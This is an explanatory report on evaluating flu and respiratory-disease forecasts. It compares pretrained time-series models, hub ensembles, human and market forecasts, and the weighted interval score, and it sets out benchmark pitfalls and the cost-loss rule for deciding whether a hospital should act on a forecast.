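Pretraining reduced the forecast error of one model, PatchTST. Its average error was 0.439 when it learned only from flu-like illness, 0.412 when it was pretrained on flu hospitalisations, and 0.422 when it was pretrained on unrelated data from California road traffic. The gains were largest in absolute terms at longer range. Pretraining on hospitalisations cut the error from 0.722 to 0.678 at four weeks, compared with 0.129 to 0.124 at one week. This improvement is useful, but it doesn't make four-week forecasts reliable.

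Chronos, a family of models pretrained on many kinds of time series, did less well. The best version had an average error of 0.683 without any training on flu data. It was competitive one week ahead, with an error of 0.151 against 0.145 for ARIMA, a traditional statistical method. At four weeks, Chronos had a much lower error than ARIMA. Chronos was at a disadvantage because most of its competitors had trained on flu data, but the comparison is a fair guide for an agency that hopes to use such a model without adapting it.

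A newer version has done better in Europe. *Chronos-2* (2026) compared it, again without training it on the disease, with the ensemble of RespiCast, the European forecast hub for respiratory illness. The model used only the past values of each series and was competitive with the ensemble at short range. An agency with no modelling staff might therefore get a reasonable one-week forecast at little cost.

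Small models can still forecast best when the record is short. When Jafari and colleagues compared models on about three years of hospitalisation data, a deliberately tiny LSTM did best among those that used no extra data. Its average error was 27% lower than PatchTST's. A system that combines several pretrained models did best overall, on both illness and hospitalisations. Jafari and colleagues developed that system themselves, so a comparison by another team would be valuable.

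The study scored only single-number forecasts. Hospitals need prediction intervals to judge how bad a week could get, and a model with the smallest average error may still produce poor intervals. Readers also can't rank these models against Flusion from the published figures, because the two studies used different targets and scores.

### How an ensemble works, and when it doesn't help

Suppose three models predict 9,000, 12,000 and 20,000 admissions. The median is the middle value, 12,000. If 14,000 people are then admitted, the median is off by 2,000, and the other two forecasts are off by 5,000 and 6,000. A different model may be closest in another week, and an official can't know in advance which one. Using the median avoids the worst forecasts, although it is rarely the best forecast in any one week.

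The median also protects against a single wild prediction. If a data error changed the third forecast from 20,000 to 200,000, the median would still be 12,000, while the mean would jump from about 13,700 to 73,700. FluSight teams submit quantiles, so the hub can take the median at each quantile and produce prediction intervals.

The median of several models' forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest. If 25,000 people are admitted and three models all forecast fewer, their median is too low as well. Adding more models helps only if some of them make different mistakes.

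Averaging forecasts reduces error less when the models' errors are correlated. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the typical error by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 46 forecasts, the number CDC listed in November 2026, the typical error would fall by 85% if the errors were independent, but by only 10% if their correlation were 0.8. At that correlation, adding a thousand more forecasts would hardly reduce the error further. Using the median instead of the mean gives much the same result.

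FluSight models are likely to make similar mistakes because they use the same hospital reports and are trained on the same few seasons. In early 2024, flu admissions in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan peaked a second time, after the peak near Christmas. Both Flusion and the FluSight ensemble had wrongly predicted that admissions would keep falling, according to Ray and colleagues. Agreement among the forecasts was therefore weak evidence that the decline would continue.

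Flusion's own components give a small example of why variety matters. The main gradient-boosting model scored 0.625, where lower is better. Combining it with a close relative that scored 0.698 alone gave 0.628, which is slightly worse. Combining it with a simple statistical model that scored 0.815 alone gave 0.618. The weaker model helped more, presumably because its errors were less similar to the main model's. These differences are too small to prove the point, but they follow the pattern that the formula predicts. A hub that wants a better ensemble should look for new data and different methods before it adds another version of a model it already has.

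### Which models have led FluSight

The widest review, CDC's *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), covers forecasts from ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25, leaving out 2020–21. No type of model was consistently best. In the six seasons before the pandemic, when teams predicted doctor visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the four later seasons, when teams predicted hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference between the types. The FluSight ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every season.

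One machine-learning model can forecast best even if machine-learning models as a group are no better than the rest, because the group also includes weak models. CDC's categories are also loose. For the *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, CDC staff sorted models by words in their descriptions and consulted the teams about the resulting categories. They counted a model as having machine-learning components if its description included "neural", "random forest" or "Bayesian", although many Bayesian models are conventional statistics. Comparing such groups is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular design is good.

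Experience may matter as much as the type of model. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice probably helps, but weaker teams may also drop out sooner, which would produce the same pattern.

A team's score for a season also reflects the changes it makes during that season. Shemetov and Weber report that Carnegie Mellon started 2024–25 with an average of three simple methods and changed the weights a week later. In December it added a model trained on data from the same part of past seasons, and in January it added data on emergency-department visits.

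Recent results also show that the baseline is hard to beat. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) provides the figures for the first two seasons, and CDC's evaluation provides those for the third.

| Season | Models that beat the baseline | Position of the FluSight ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | Second |
| 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | Fifth |
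| 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | Second |

Nearly a third of the models in 2023–24 did worse than the baseline, so a health department choosing a supplier should ask for a model's relative weighted interval score (WIS) before asking how it works.

Flusion has the best-documented win. It was the only model to beat the ensemble in CDC's evaluation of the 2023–24 season, which used relative WIS on the logarithm of admissions so that the largest states wouldn't dominate. It also came first in the analysis by Ray and colleagues, which used raw counts. Rankings can change with the score used, so coming first on both scales is stronger evidence than coming first on one.

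It is less clear which model forecast best in 2024–25. Shemetov and Weber place Carnegie Mellon's flu model in the top five, but they add that the leading scores were all similar and that most of their model's error came around the peak. Because the scores were so close, the exact ranking is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

In KJZZ's *This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective*, Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University says that his team's model was the "top individual approach" in two of three seasons and near the top in the other. This claim is difficult to reconcile with the other rankings. The model relies on three regularities: a seasonal virus returns at about the same time each year, neighbouring states have similar epidemics, and a small or large season in one state usually means the same in others. The team built it for US flu and now uses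 it for COVID-19, RSV and forecasts in other countries.

Fox doesn't name the seasons or the score. If the seasons are the three from 2023–24 to 2025–26, Flusion won the first by CDC's measure and Google reportedly won the last, so Fox's model could have won only one. The claims could all be true if "individual" excludes ensembles. Flusion averages three models, and Google's entry appears as "FluEns" in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026). Fox may also be counting results for another disease. Until someone publishes the seasons and scores, the claim is good evidence that Fox's model is competitive, but not that it beat Flusion or Google's model.

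For most users, the ensemble is still the sensible default. Officials have to choose a model before they know which will forecast best, and the one that did best last season may not do so again. The ensemble ranked fifth in 2022–23, but its record over ten seasons is more consistent than that of any type of model in the review.

### Human forecasters and prediction markets

People can account for things missing from a model's data, such as a school closure announced yesterday or a laboratory that has stopped reporting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bosse and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to forecast cases and deaths in Germany and Poland, and combined their forecasts. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) was 11% lower than that of an ensemble of models for cases, but 26% higher for deaths. This is probably because deaths follow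 cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate, while new cases depend more on behaviour and policy. The crowd was also overconfident, so its intervals were too narrow.

This suggests using people where data are sparse or the situation has just changed, and models where the outcome follows from figures already available. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) argues for combining the two, particularly now that health departments have fewer staff. It compares public-health officials' forecasts with a model's on two questions about Pennsylvania's 2024–25 flu season. Two questions about one season in one state are too few to show who forecasts better, but they can show how such a comparison would work.

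Experts also forecast whole seasons, much further ahead than FluSight does. In August 2025, CDC published an outlook for the coming winter's respiratory diseases. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak was within the expected range, but the individual diseases didn't behave as the experts had expected. The outlook would therefore have been more useful to a hospital planning its total number of beds than to one ordering flu antivirals.

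Prediction markets also collect human judgement, by letting traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when weekly flu admissions pass 30,000 trades at 40 cents, the implied probability is about 40%. Traders can profit from useful information, and the price can change within minutes of new information, while most hub forecasts come out once a week. But if only a few people trade, one of them can move the price a long way. Each contract also covers only one event, so a market would need many contracts to match the 23 quantiles that FluSight teams submit for every state.

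A fair test would compare the market price with a model's probability for the same event at the same moment, across many events. FluSight's rankings don't provide this test because they compare submitted forecasts, not market prices. Even if a market matched the best models, its accuracy may partly reflect theirs, because traders can read the public hub forecasts before they trade.

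## How to test a forecast's accuracy and stated uncertainty

A model's place in a ranking depends on how the evaluator measures error. A fair test has to cover both the central estimate and the stated uncertainty. If a forecast range is too narrow, a hospital that prepares for the top of it could still run short of beds.

### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of observed values that fall inside a model's prediction intervals. If a model issued 200 intervals and 180 of them contained the reported admissions, its coverage was 90%. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated model has coverage close to the stated level for all its intervals, while an overconfident model has coverage well below it.

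Measuring coverage takes many forecasts. If a state receives 30 weekly forecasts in a season, sound 95% intervals would miss the outcome once or twice on average. Intervals that cover only 85% of outcomes would miss four or five times on average, but in about one season in three they would miss three times or fewer, too few to distinguish them confidently from sound ones. Even this calculation assumes that the weeks are independent. An unexpected turn in an epidemic can make a model wrong for several weeks and in many states at once, so thousands of forecasts from one season amount to far fewer separate tests.

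A forecast can have good coverage without being useful. Someone who gave a range from zero to the whole population in 19 weeks out of 20, and a range that was sure to miss in the other week, would achieve 95% coverage. Delphi, the forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found a milder case in one of its own flu models in 2024–25. The model pooled past seasons from every state and issued what was effectively a single prediction, scaled to each state's population. Its 90% intervals had 90% coverage, but its forecasts were otherwise quite inaccurate.

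### The weighted interval score

Forecast hubs rely on the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, calls the de facto standard in the field. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how the score penalises forecasts for wide prediction intervals and for outcomes that fall outside them.

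The calculation starts with a score for one interval. Let l and u be its lower and upper ends, y the observed value, and α the probability that the interval leaves out, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The interval score is:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. WIS combines K such intervals with the median forecast, m:

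WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all K intervals of (α/2) × IS] / (K + ½)

The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the same units as the data, and lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used 11 prediction intervals, from 10% to 98%, when calculating WIS.

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each admission by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds 1 to the sum in the square brackets. Each admission of interval width adds 0.25 for a 50% interval and 0.025 for a 95% interval.

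Suppose a hospital system reports 190 admissions. Model A had forecast a median of 100, with a 50% interval of 85–120 and a 95% interval of 60–170. The baseline model had forecast a median of 95, with a 50% interval of 75–115 and a 95% interval of 40–200.

| Part of the sum | Model A | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Half the median's error | ½ × 90 = 45 | ½ × 95 = 47.5 |
| Width of the 50% interval | 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 | 0.25 × 40 = 10 |
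| Distance outside the 50% interval | 190 − 120 = 70 | 190 − 115 = 75 |
| Width of the 95% interval | 0.025 × 110 = 2.75 | 0.025 × 160 = 4 |
| Distance outside the 95% interval | 190 − 170 = 20 | 0 |
| Total | 146.5 | 136.5 |
| WIS (total divided by 2.5) | 58.6 | 54.6 |

Model A's relative WIS is 58.6 / 54.6 = 1.07, so it did worse than the baseline, although its median was closer to the outcome. It did better on every line except the last, because the outcome was 20 admissions above the upper limit of its 95% interval. With the same median and 50% interval but a 95% interval of 60–200, Model A would have scored 50.9 and beaten the baseline.

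A forecaster can't improve this score on average by widening every interval. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one admission adds a penalty of 0.025 whatever happens, and removes a penalty of 1 if the outcome is higher still. The change is worth making only if the forecaster thinks the chance of a higher outcome is above 2.5%, and the top of a 95% interval should be where that chance is 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to the other intervals. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe.

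WIS can also identify the better of two models when coverage would rank it lower. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts from two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, in the 2016–17 flu season. SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes and KCDE's contained all of them, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to the target. But the two models' intervals were about equally wide, and KCDE's were better placed. KCDE's average WIS was 0.25 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.35 for SARIMA.

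Older FluSight results use the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to the observed outcome. Bracher and colleagues give an example of two forecasts of bed demand that are both far too low, one with an average of 60 beds and a wide spread, the other with an average of 80 and a narrower spread. The logarithmic score ranks the wide forecast higher because it gave the outcome slightly more probability, while WIS ranks the narrower one higher because it came closer. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the wide forecast and 128 under the narrower one, so the WIS ranking serves the hospital better here. Hines and colleagues used a version of the logarithmic score for the seasons before the pandemic and relative WIS for those since 2021, so the scores alone can't show whether forecasts have improved over the decade.

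### Comparing scores between models

Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a relative WIS. FluSight's baseline carries the latest value forward, while *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA, a statistical method that also follows recent trends. A score of 0.9 in one study is therefore not equivalent to 0.9 in the other.

Missing forecasts can also distort comparisons, because a team that skips the hardest weeks will have a better average score. Evaluators often deal with this by comparing models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both teams submitted. They divide one model's average WIS by the other's, repeat this for every competitor, and take the geometric mean of the ratios. For a model with ratios of 0.8 and 0.9 against its two competitors, and 1 against itself, the result is the cube root of 0.72, or about 0.90. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital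 admissions* used this method to assess COVID-19 models in England. The average model scores 1, so a score below 1 may mean only that a model beat typical competitors. To show that it beat the baseline, the evaluator has to divide its score by the baseline's.

Model rankings can be fragile when scores are close, as they were in the 2024–25 flu season. On the public dashboard, a model called PSI-PROF had the lowest average WIS, at 128.6, compared with 139.7 for Carnegie Mellon's entry and 140.8 for the FluSight ensemble. Delphi found that the standard deviation of a model's scores was usually larger than their average, so a few very bad weeks could decide the order. Bracher and colleagues say that the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual significance test for comparing two forecasters, has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many places at once. A buyer can at least check whether a model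 still leads after removing its competitors' worst few weeks.

### Raw counts or logarithms

Averages of the raw weighted interval score (WIS) depend mostly on the largest states, where errors are larger because there are more patients. For example, a single-number forecast that is 10% too high misses by 100 admissions in a state that reports 1,000, but by only 2 in a state that reports 20.

| | Model X | Model Y |
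|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the large state (1,000 reported) | 950 | 900 |
| Forecast for the small state (20 reported) | 40 | 22 |
| Average error in admissions | 35 | 51 |
| Average error in logarithms | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Model X scores better on raw counts, although its forecast for the small state was twice the actual number. Model Y scores much better on logarithms because it was within about 10% in both states. The difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the numbers, so a forecast that is double the outcome has an error of 0.69 in a state of any size. For this reason, CDC takes the natural logarithm of forecasts and outcomes before it calculates WIS. It also left national forecasts out of its 2023–24 evaluation because national counts are much larger than any state's.

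Taking logarithms also changes the penalties for missing a rise or overshooting a peak. If admissions double from 100 to 200, a model that predicted no growth has an error of 100 on raw counts, and one that predicted a rise to 400 has an error of 200. On the log scale their errors are equal, because each forecast is wrong by a factor of two. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logarithmic error measures how well a model predicted the epidemic's growth rate.

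One study rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 hub on a logarithmic scale, using forecasts for 32 locations from March 2021 to December 2022. Overshooting after a peak had contributed heavily to the scores on raw counts, while missing the start of a wave mattered more on the logarithmic scale. The rankings changed considerably. For case forecasts, a model that tended to overshoot did relatively better on the logarithmic scale, and the baseline did relatively worse because its intervals often reached down to zero, which made them extremely wide on that scale. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales.

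In the worked example with 190 admissions, logarithms reduce Model A's relative WIS from 1.07 to 1.01, almost a tie with the baseline.

Neither scale is right for every user. Bracher and colleagues defend scoring on raw counts because it gives the most weight to the places and weeks with the most patients, which suits a national agency that allocates supplies. A small state should look at its own results, because in 2023–24 models generally had a smaller advantage over the baseline in places with few people, such as Alaska and Puerto Rico, than in Texas and California.

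Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring keeps the score proper, but taking logarithms of the finished scores doesn't. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues that averaged the logarithms of the scores, a forecaster scored best by stating a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1. CDC describes its relative WIS as a comparison of geometric means. If CDC took geometric means of individual scores, which amounts to averaging their logarithms, its ranking may slightly favour overconfident models. This is unlikely to overturn a clear lead, but it's another reason to look at coverage alongside the ranking.

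### Why tests on past data flatter a model

Developers often test a new model by running it on past seasons. This takes little time or money, but it can make the model look better than it would have been at the time.

Late reports and corrections can change figures after they are first published. *A Retrospective Evaluation of Backfill Estimation Models for Influenza, COVID-19, and RSV* reports that since November 2024 the US hospital reporting system has issued preliminary weekly figures on Wednesdays and updated ones on Fridays. Shemetov and Weber describe some of the 2024–25 flu revisions as massive, including those in New Hampshire, Arizona, Minnesota and Missouri.

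When Delphi reran its flu model on the latest data, the score improved by about 20%, and most of the gain came while admissions were rising or near their peak. The same comparison for COVID-19 showed no significant difference, so testers can't assume how large the advantage will be. Correcting the early figures is also difficult. When Delphi replaced them with estimates meant to be more accurate, the COVID-19 forecasts were about as likely to get worse as to improve, and the flu forecasts got worse.

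The remedy is to keep archived versions of the data. For each past forecast date, the tester gives the model only the figures available that day, then scores the forecast against the final count. The archive must include every input, since emergency-department figures are revised too. The retrospective test of Google's ERA on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season lacked this safeguard.

Developers can also benefit from hindsight when they choose a model. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on last winter's data and reports the best. Some of that version's lead will be luck, and the team will have learned from the same winter which features to add, so the result can be misleading even if nobody cheated.

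Looking back over the 2024–25 season, Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group found that one of its COVID-19 models, which used emergency-department visits, would have beaten the hub's ensemble on every measure. But the group opened the season with an average of simple methods, one of which did unusually badly because the winter wave came late, and switched entirely to the better model only in February. The forecasts it submitted, which are the ones a health department would have received that winter, had an average WIS of 44.8, compared with 35.2 for the ensemble.

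Submitting forecasts to a hub in advance prevents this. Researchers can also register their evaluation methods beforehand, so that they can't choose a favourable score afterwards. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* is an example.

Language models carry an additional risk that their training text includes later accounts of the epidemic. This risk casts doubt on PandemicLLM's retrospective results, and using archived data can't remove it because the model may already have learned from those accounts.

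The test period should begin after the training cut-off, the date of the latest material used to train the model. Any later training moves the cut-off, so a test period that works for one version of a model may be useless for the next. A model with access to web search also needs to be blocked from recent pages.

Live submission to a hub avoids all of these problems, as long as the team can't revise its entries. But it is slow, because a flu model gets only one season a year, and one season may be unlike the next. Developers still need tests on past data to decide which models to test live.

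### What two large benchmarks can establish

Two collections published in 2026 let researchers test models on many past epidemics. They are much broader than any single hub, but neither can replace live forecasts.

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue, measles and tuberculosis. Two pretrained time-series models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, generally had the lowest errors. TimesFM ranked best at long range (30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months, depending on the dataset) and Chronos-2 at medium and short range, but the differences between the two were not statistically significant. Simpler machine-learning methods were competitive at short range and sometimes did better on small datasets with many zeros.

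The results from Panja and colleagues are useful evidence that pretrained models can work for a variety of diseases, and a good reason to enter the models in live trials. Panja and colleagues scored only single-number forecasts, so their results don't show whether the models are well calibrated.

The pretrained models' lead is also less secure than the significance tests suggest. All 40 datasets are public and end by May 2024, before Chronos-2 was released. In the main text, Panja and colleagues do not describe checking whether the pretrained models were trained on the test data. They also left the competing models at their default settings, and acknowledge that tuning could improve them. COVID-19 accounts for 21 of the datasets and influenza for only two, so the average result is weak evidence of how well the models forecast flu.

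The simple baseline, which carries the latest value forward, had the highest typical error at every forecast range in *EpiCastBench*, but it beat nine of the 28 models in live FluSight forecasts for 2023–24. The two tests cover different diseases, and *EpiCastBench* uses much longer forecast ranges, where this baseline works badly. Even so, an agency shouldn't assume that a model that beats the baseline in a benchmark will also beat it in live use.

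*IDOBE* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) divides long disease records into 10,799 separate outbreaks of 13 diseases to test how well models forecast a new outbreak with little history of its own. It tests 11 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, including prediction intervals. Exponential smoothing, a simple statistical method, did best before the peak, and a neural network called TFT did best after it. A group of simpler neural networks did well in both phases.

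Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to the training and test sets at random rather than by date. A neural network could therefore train on a flu wave in one state and be tested on the same winter's wave in the state next door, or train on data from 2024 and be tested on data from 2022. The researchers also added four weeks of data to both ends of each outbreak, so successive outbreaks overlap and some weeks may appear in both sets. The statistical methods did not benefit from this, because the researchers fitted them only to the earlier weeks of the outbreak being forecast. Exponential smoothing's lead before the peak is more convincing because the methods trained on other outbreaks had this advantage.

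*IDOBE* also identifies outbreaks in hindsight, using software to find the low points between waves and discarding any wave shorter than eight weeks or longer than a year. In real time, nobody knows whether three weeks of rising counts will become an epidemic or fade away. *IDOBE* can therefore test how well a model follows a wave that did develop, but it can't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

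Another problem is that the benchmark's main score for intervals divides WIS by the number later observed, which Bosse and colleagues warn can make a score improper. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of 150 admissions and a 40% chance of 50, and must give one number. On ordinary absolute error, forecasting 150 is better, with an expected error of 40 compared with 60 for forecasting 50. After division by the outcome, forecasting 50 is better, with an expected score of 0.4 compared with 0.8. The score therefore rewards forecasting fewer admissions than the forecaster really expects, and in a hospital low forecasts are often more dangerous than high ones.

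The published values are also hard to interpret. TFT's normalised score averages 3.3, meaning a WIS more than three times the observed number, although its median forecasts missed by only 61% on average. WIS is usually lower than the median's own error unless the intervals are extremely wide. The formula printed in *IDOBE* applies the weight α/2 to the interval widths but not to the penalties for observations outside the intervals, which would inflate the scores if the researchers calculated them that way. Readers should not compare these scores with a hub's.

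The averages have limited relevance to a modern hospital because 71% of the outbreaks are of polio, measles, scarlet fever, smallpox or diphtheria, in records that end by 1997. Flu hospitalisations account for 3%. A stricter version of the benchmark would train models only on outbreaks that ended before the test outbreaks began, or withhold one disease from training to imitate the arrival of a new one.

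### How often real intervals have been too narrow

Evidence from live forecasts suggests that overconfidence is common, though it varies with the disease and the season.

*Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) assessed the European hub's ensemble over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The ensemble forecast flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries, one to four weeks ahead. It beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks. The evaluators judged its prediction intervals reliable on the whole but found that they tended to be too narrow, particularly in certain countries. An ensemble can therefore be the most accurate forecast available and still be overconfident. Its advantage shrank in some weeks, which the evaluators think was probably due to fewer participating teams, noisy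 or late data, and the course of the epidemics.

Carnegie Mellon's summary of the 2024–25 US season found a more widespread problem among individual flu models, most of which had coverage well below 95% for their 95% intervals. Only about a quarter of the models had coverage between 40% and 60% for their 50% intervals. COVID-19 forecasts did somewhat better, though most teams' intervals still tended to be too narrow. Carnegie Mellon's own 95% intervals for COVID-19 had coverage within one percentage point of 95%.

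Shemetov and Weber call the 2024–25 flu season the worst in 15 years and very different from the previous two, which were effectively the only earlier seasons of hospital data that their models could learn from. Two seasons give a model little basis for estimating how bad another might get. Many models, including some of the best, predicted the 2024–25 decline far too early. In the milder 2023–24 season, nine FluSight models, including the ensemble, had coverage above 90% for their 95% intervals, and Flusion's intervals were slightly too wide. A model's coverage in an ordinary winter may therefore be a poor guide to its coverage in an extreme one, and coverage tends to drop at peaks even in ordinary winters.

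If a model's 95% intervals have contained only 85% of past outcomes, a planner should expect an outcome outside the interval about one week in seven, not one in 20. Coverage does not show whether those outcomes were above or below the interval, but only the high ones leave a hospital short of beds. WIS can be split into separate penalties for forecasts that were too low and too high, so a hospital should ask for those figures as well as the total.

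## When a forecast justifies action

Suppose a forecast gives a 25% chance that flu admissions will exceed a hospital's capacity. Whether the hospital should open extra beds depends on what the beds cost and how much harm they would prevent. Two hospitals could therefore trust the same forecast and reasonably make different decisions.

### The cost-loss rule

Imagine a hospital that can open a surge ward for $200,000. If a surge comes while the ward is shut, the hospital and its patients lose $1,000,000. Call the cost C, the loss L and the probability of a surge p. Opening the ward costs C whether or not the surge comes. Keeping it shut costs L if the surge comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages p × L. Opening the ward is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or:

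p > C/L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. Here it is 200,000 / 1,000,000, so the hospital should open the ward when the chance of a surge is above 20%. This assumes the ward would prevent the whole loss. The rule comes from weather forecasting, and *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to flu.

An error in the forecast probability costs the hospital money only if it leads to the wrong decision:

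| Model's probability | True risk | Decision | Average cost of the decision | Average cost of the alternative | Average cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | Keep shut | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 10% | Open | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 25% | 90% | Open | $200,000 | $900,000 | None |
| 19% | 21% | Keep shut | $210,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |

If the true risk is 90%, a forecast of 25% does no harm, because the hospital opens the ward in either case. A forecast of 19% when the true risk is 21% leads to the wrong decision, but this adds little cost on average because the two options cost nearly the same. The average cost of a wrong decision is L times the gap between the true risk and the cost-loss ratio.

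Standard accuracy scores can fail to reflect the difference in cost between forecasts that are too high and too low. Gerlee and colleagues prove that if outcomes follow a normal distribution, two forecasts have the same expected weighted interval score (WIS) when they differ only in that one is too high and the other too low by the same amount. But if the true risk is 30%, a forecast low enough to keep the ward shut costs $100,000 more on average than one that is too high.

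Nobody knows the true risk of a surge, but a hospital can check how often surges followed the model's past forecasts. If they followed a quarter of its 10% forecasts, the hospital should treat the next 10% forecast as about 25% and open the ward.

Many forecasts give quantiles rather than the probability of a surge. If the forecast's 80th percentile is above the hospital's capacity, the chance of a surge is above 20%. A hospital can't apply the rule using only a range with no stated probability, like the one in CDC's written summary.

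The cost-loss ratio can also determine how much to buy. If each reserve bed costs $200 and each patient without a bed results in a $1,000 loss, the number of beds that minimizes average cost is the 80th percentile (1 − C/L) of forecast demand. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that averaging the resulting penalties over many cost-loss ratios gives WIS. This makes WIS a reasonable general measure, but its weights don't reflect any particular hospital's costs.

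### The Value Score

Gerlee and colleagues measure how much money a forecast would have saved someone who followed the cost-loss rule:

Value Score = (Eb − Ef) / (Eb − Ep)

Ef is the average expense of acting on the forecast. Eb is the expense of acting on a baseline probability, the share of past seasons in which the event happened. Ep is the expense with perfect foresight. A score of 1 means the forecast was as good as perfect foresight, 0 means it saved nothing compared with the baseline, and a negative score means it cost more than the baseline.

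The researchers tested old FluSight forecasts of how high each season would peak. They imagined an official who had to decide, in the first week that flu-like illness rose above CDC's usual level, whether to prepare for a severe season, for example with a vaccination campaign. A season counted as severe if flu-like illness peaked above 6.6% of doctor visits. Of the seven usable seasons, only 2017–18 was severe. The baseline probability was 32%.

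CU-BMA, a Columbia University entry that combines several models, gave a 54.5% chance of a severe season in 2017–18. Its next highest probability was 38.5%, in 2015–16, and the rest were below 10%. At the surge ward's costs, an official following CU-BMA would have prepared twice and spent $400,000. An official following the baseline would have prepared every year and spent $1,400,000, while one with perfect foresight would have spent $200,000. CU-BMA would therefore have saved $1,000,000 of the $1,200,000 that perfect foresight would have saved over the baseline, which gives it a Value Score of 0.83.

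The value ranking was very different from the official one, which used a form of the logarithmic score. CU-BMA had the highest average Value Score, 0.47, but came second to last among these models on the official score for seasonal targets. ReichLab-KDE, which does not use the current season's data, was last on the official score but second on value, with 0.06. The model ranked first on the official score, one of two similar models from Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group, had an average Value Score of −0.10. A mechanistic model, CU-EAKFC-SIRS, averaged −2.60 on value.

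With only one severe season, a single forecast can decide the result. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, CU-BMA has a perfect score because it gave a probability of 54.5% in 2017–18. If it had given 49%, its score would have been zero. The baseline was also easy to beat at some ratios. At the ward's prices, an official who never prepared would have lost $1,000,000 over the seven seasons, less than the baseline's $1,400,000.

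The averages are also hard to interpret because they cover ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, and few officials face that whole range. A model that misses the one severe season scores very poorly when preparation is very cheap. At a ratio of 0.05, for example, a model that never led the official to prepare would score about −2.2, because preparing every year would have cost so little.

A larger test found much more agreement between accuracy and value. In a master's thesis supervised by Gerlee, *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast*, Blomster (2026) tested mostly the same models on whether flu-like illness would rise by a given percentage within one to four weeks, which provided many more events. The rankings by accuracy and by value mostly agreed, and CU-BMA did poorly on both. The results may differ partly because predicting a weekly rise is a different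 task from predicting a peak, but CU-BMA's earlier success is weak evidence that it would help with other decisions. Mills, Irons and colleagues (2025), in *From metric to action*, likewise found that ensembles often, but not always, provided the most value in forecasts of COVID-19 cases.

Whether a forecast appears worth acting on also depends on the alternatives it is compared with. In *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam*, Colón-González and colleagues (2021) tested a combination of statistical models that used climate forecasts. They didn't know the real costs and losses, so they tried a range of ratios of cost to loss. The forecasts had value in 76% of provinces one month ahead and 65% four to six months ahead, although beyond three months they were less accurate than a simple seasonal baseline. They could still have value at those longer lead times because the calculation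 compared them only with always acting and never acting. Acting on the seasonal baseline might have cost even less.

### The contextual interval score

A hospital can often correct a small forecasting error before it does damage. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) accounts for this in its Weighted Contextual Interval Score. The user chooses δ, the largest error that the hospital could correct in time. For a single-number forecast, the score is the error divided by δ, up to a maximum of 1, which means the forecast was useless. If a hospital can open or close 20 beds in time, an error of 10 beds scores 0.5, and errors of 20 and 60 beds both score 1.

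For a forecast with K prediction intervals, the calculation is:

1. Divide the median's error by δ, and cap the result at 1.
2. For each interval, multiply the interval score by α/(2δ), where α is the probability that the interval leaves out, and cap the result at 1.
3. Add these numbers and divide by K + 1.

In the worked example for WIS, Model A's median was 90 admissions too low. Model A's contextual score is 0.82 if the hospital system can absorb an error of 50 admissions, and 0.64 if it can absorb 100.

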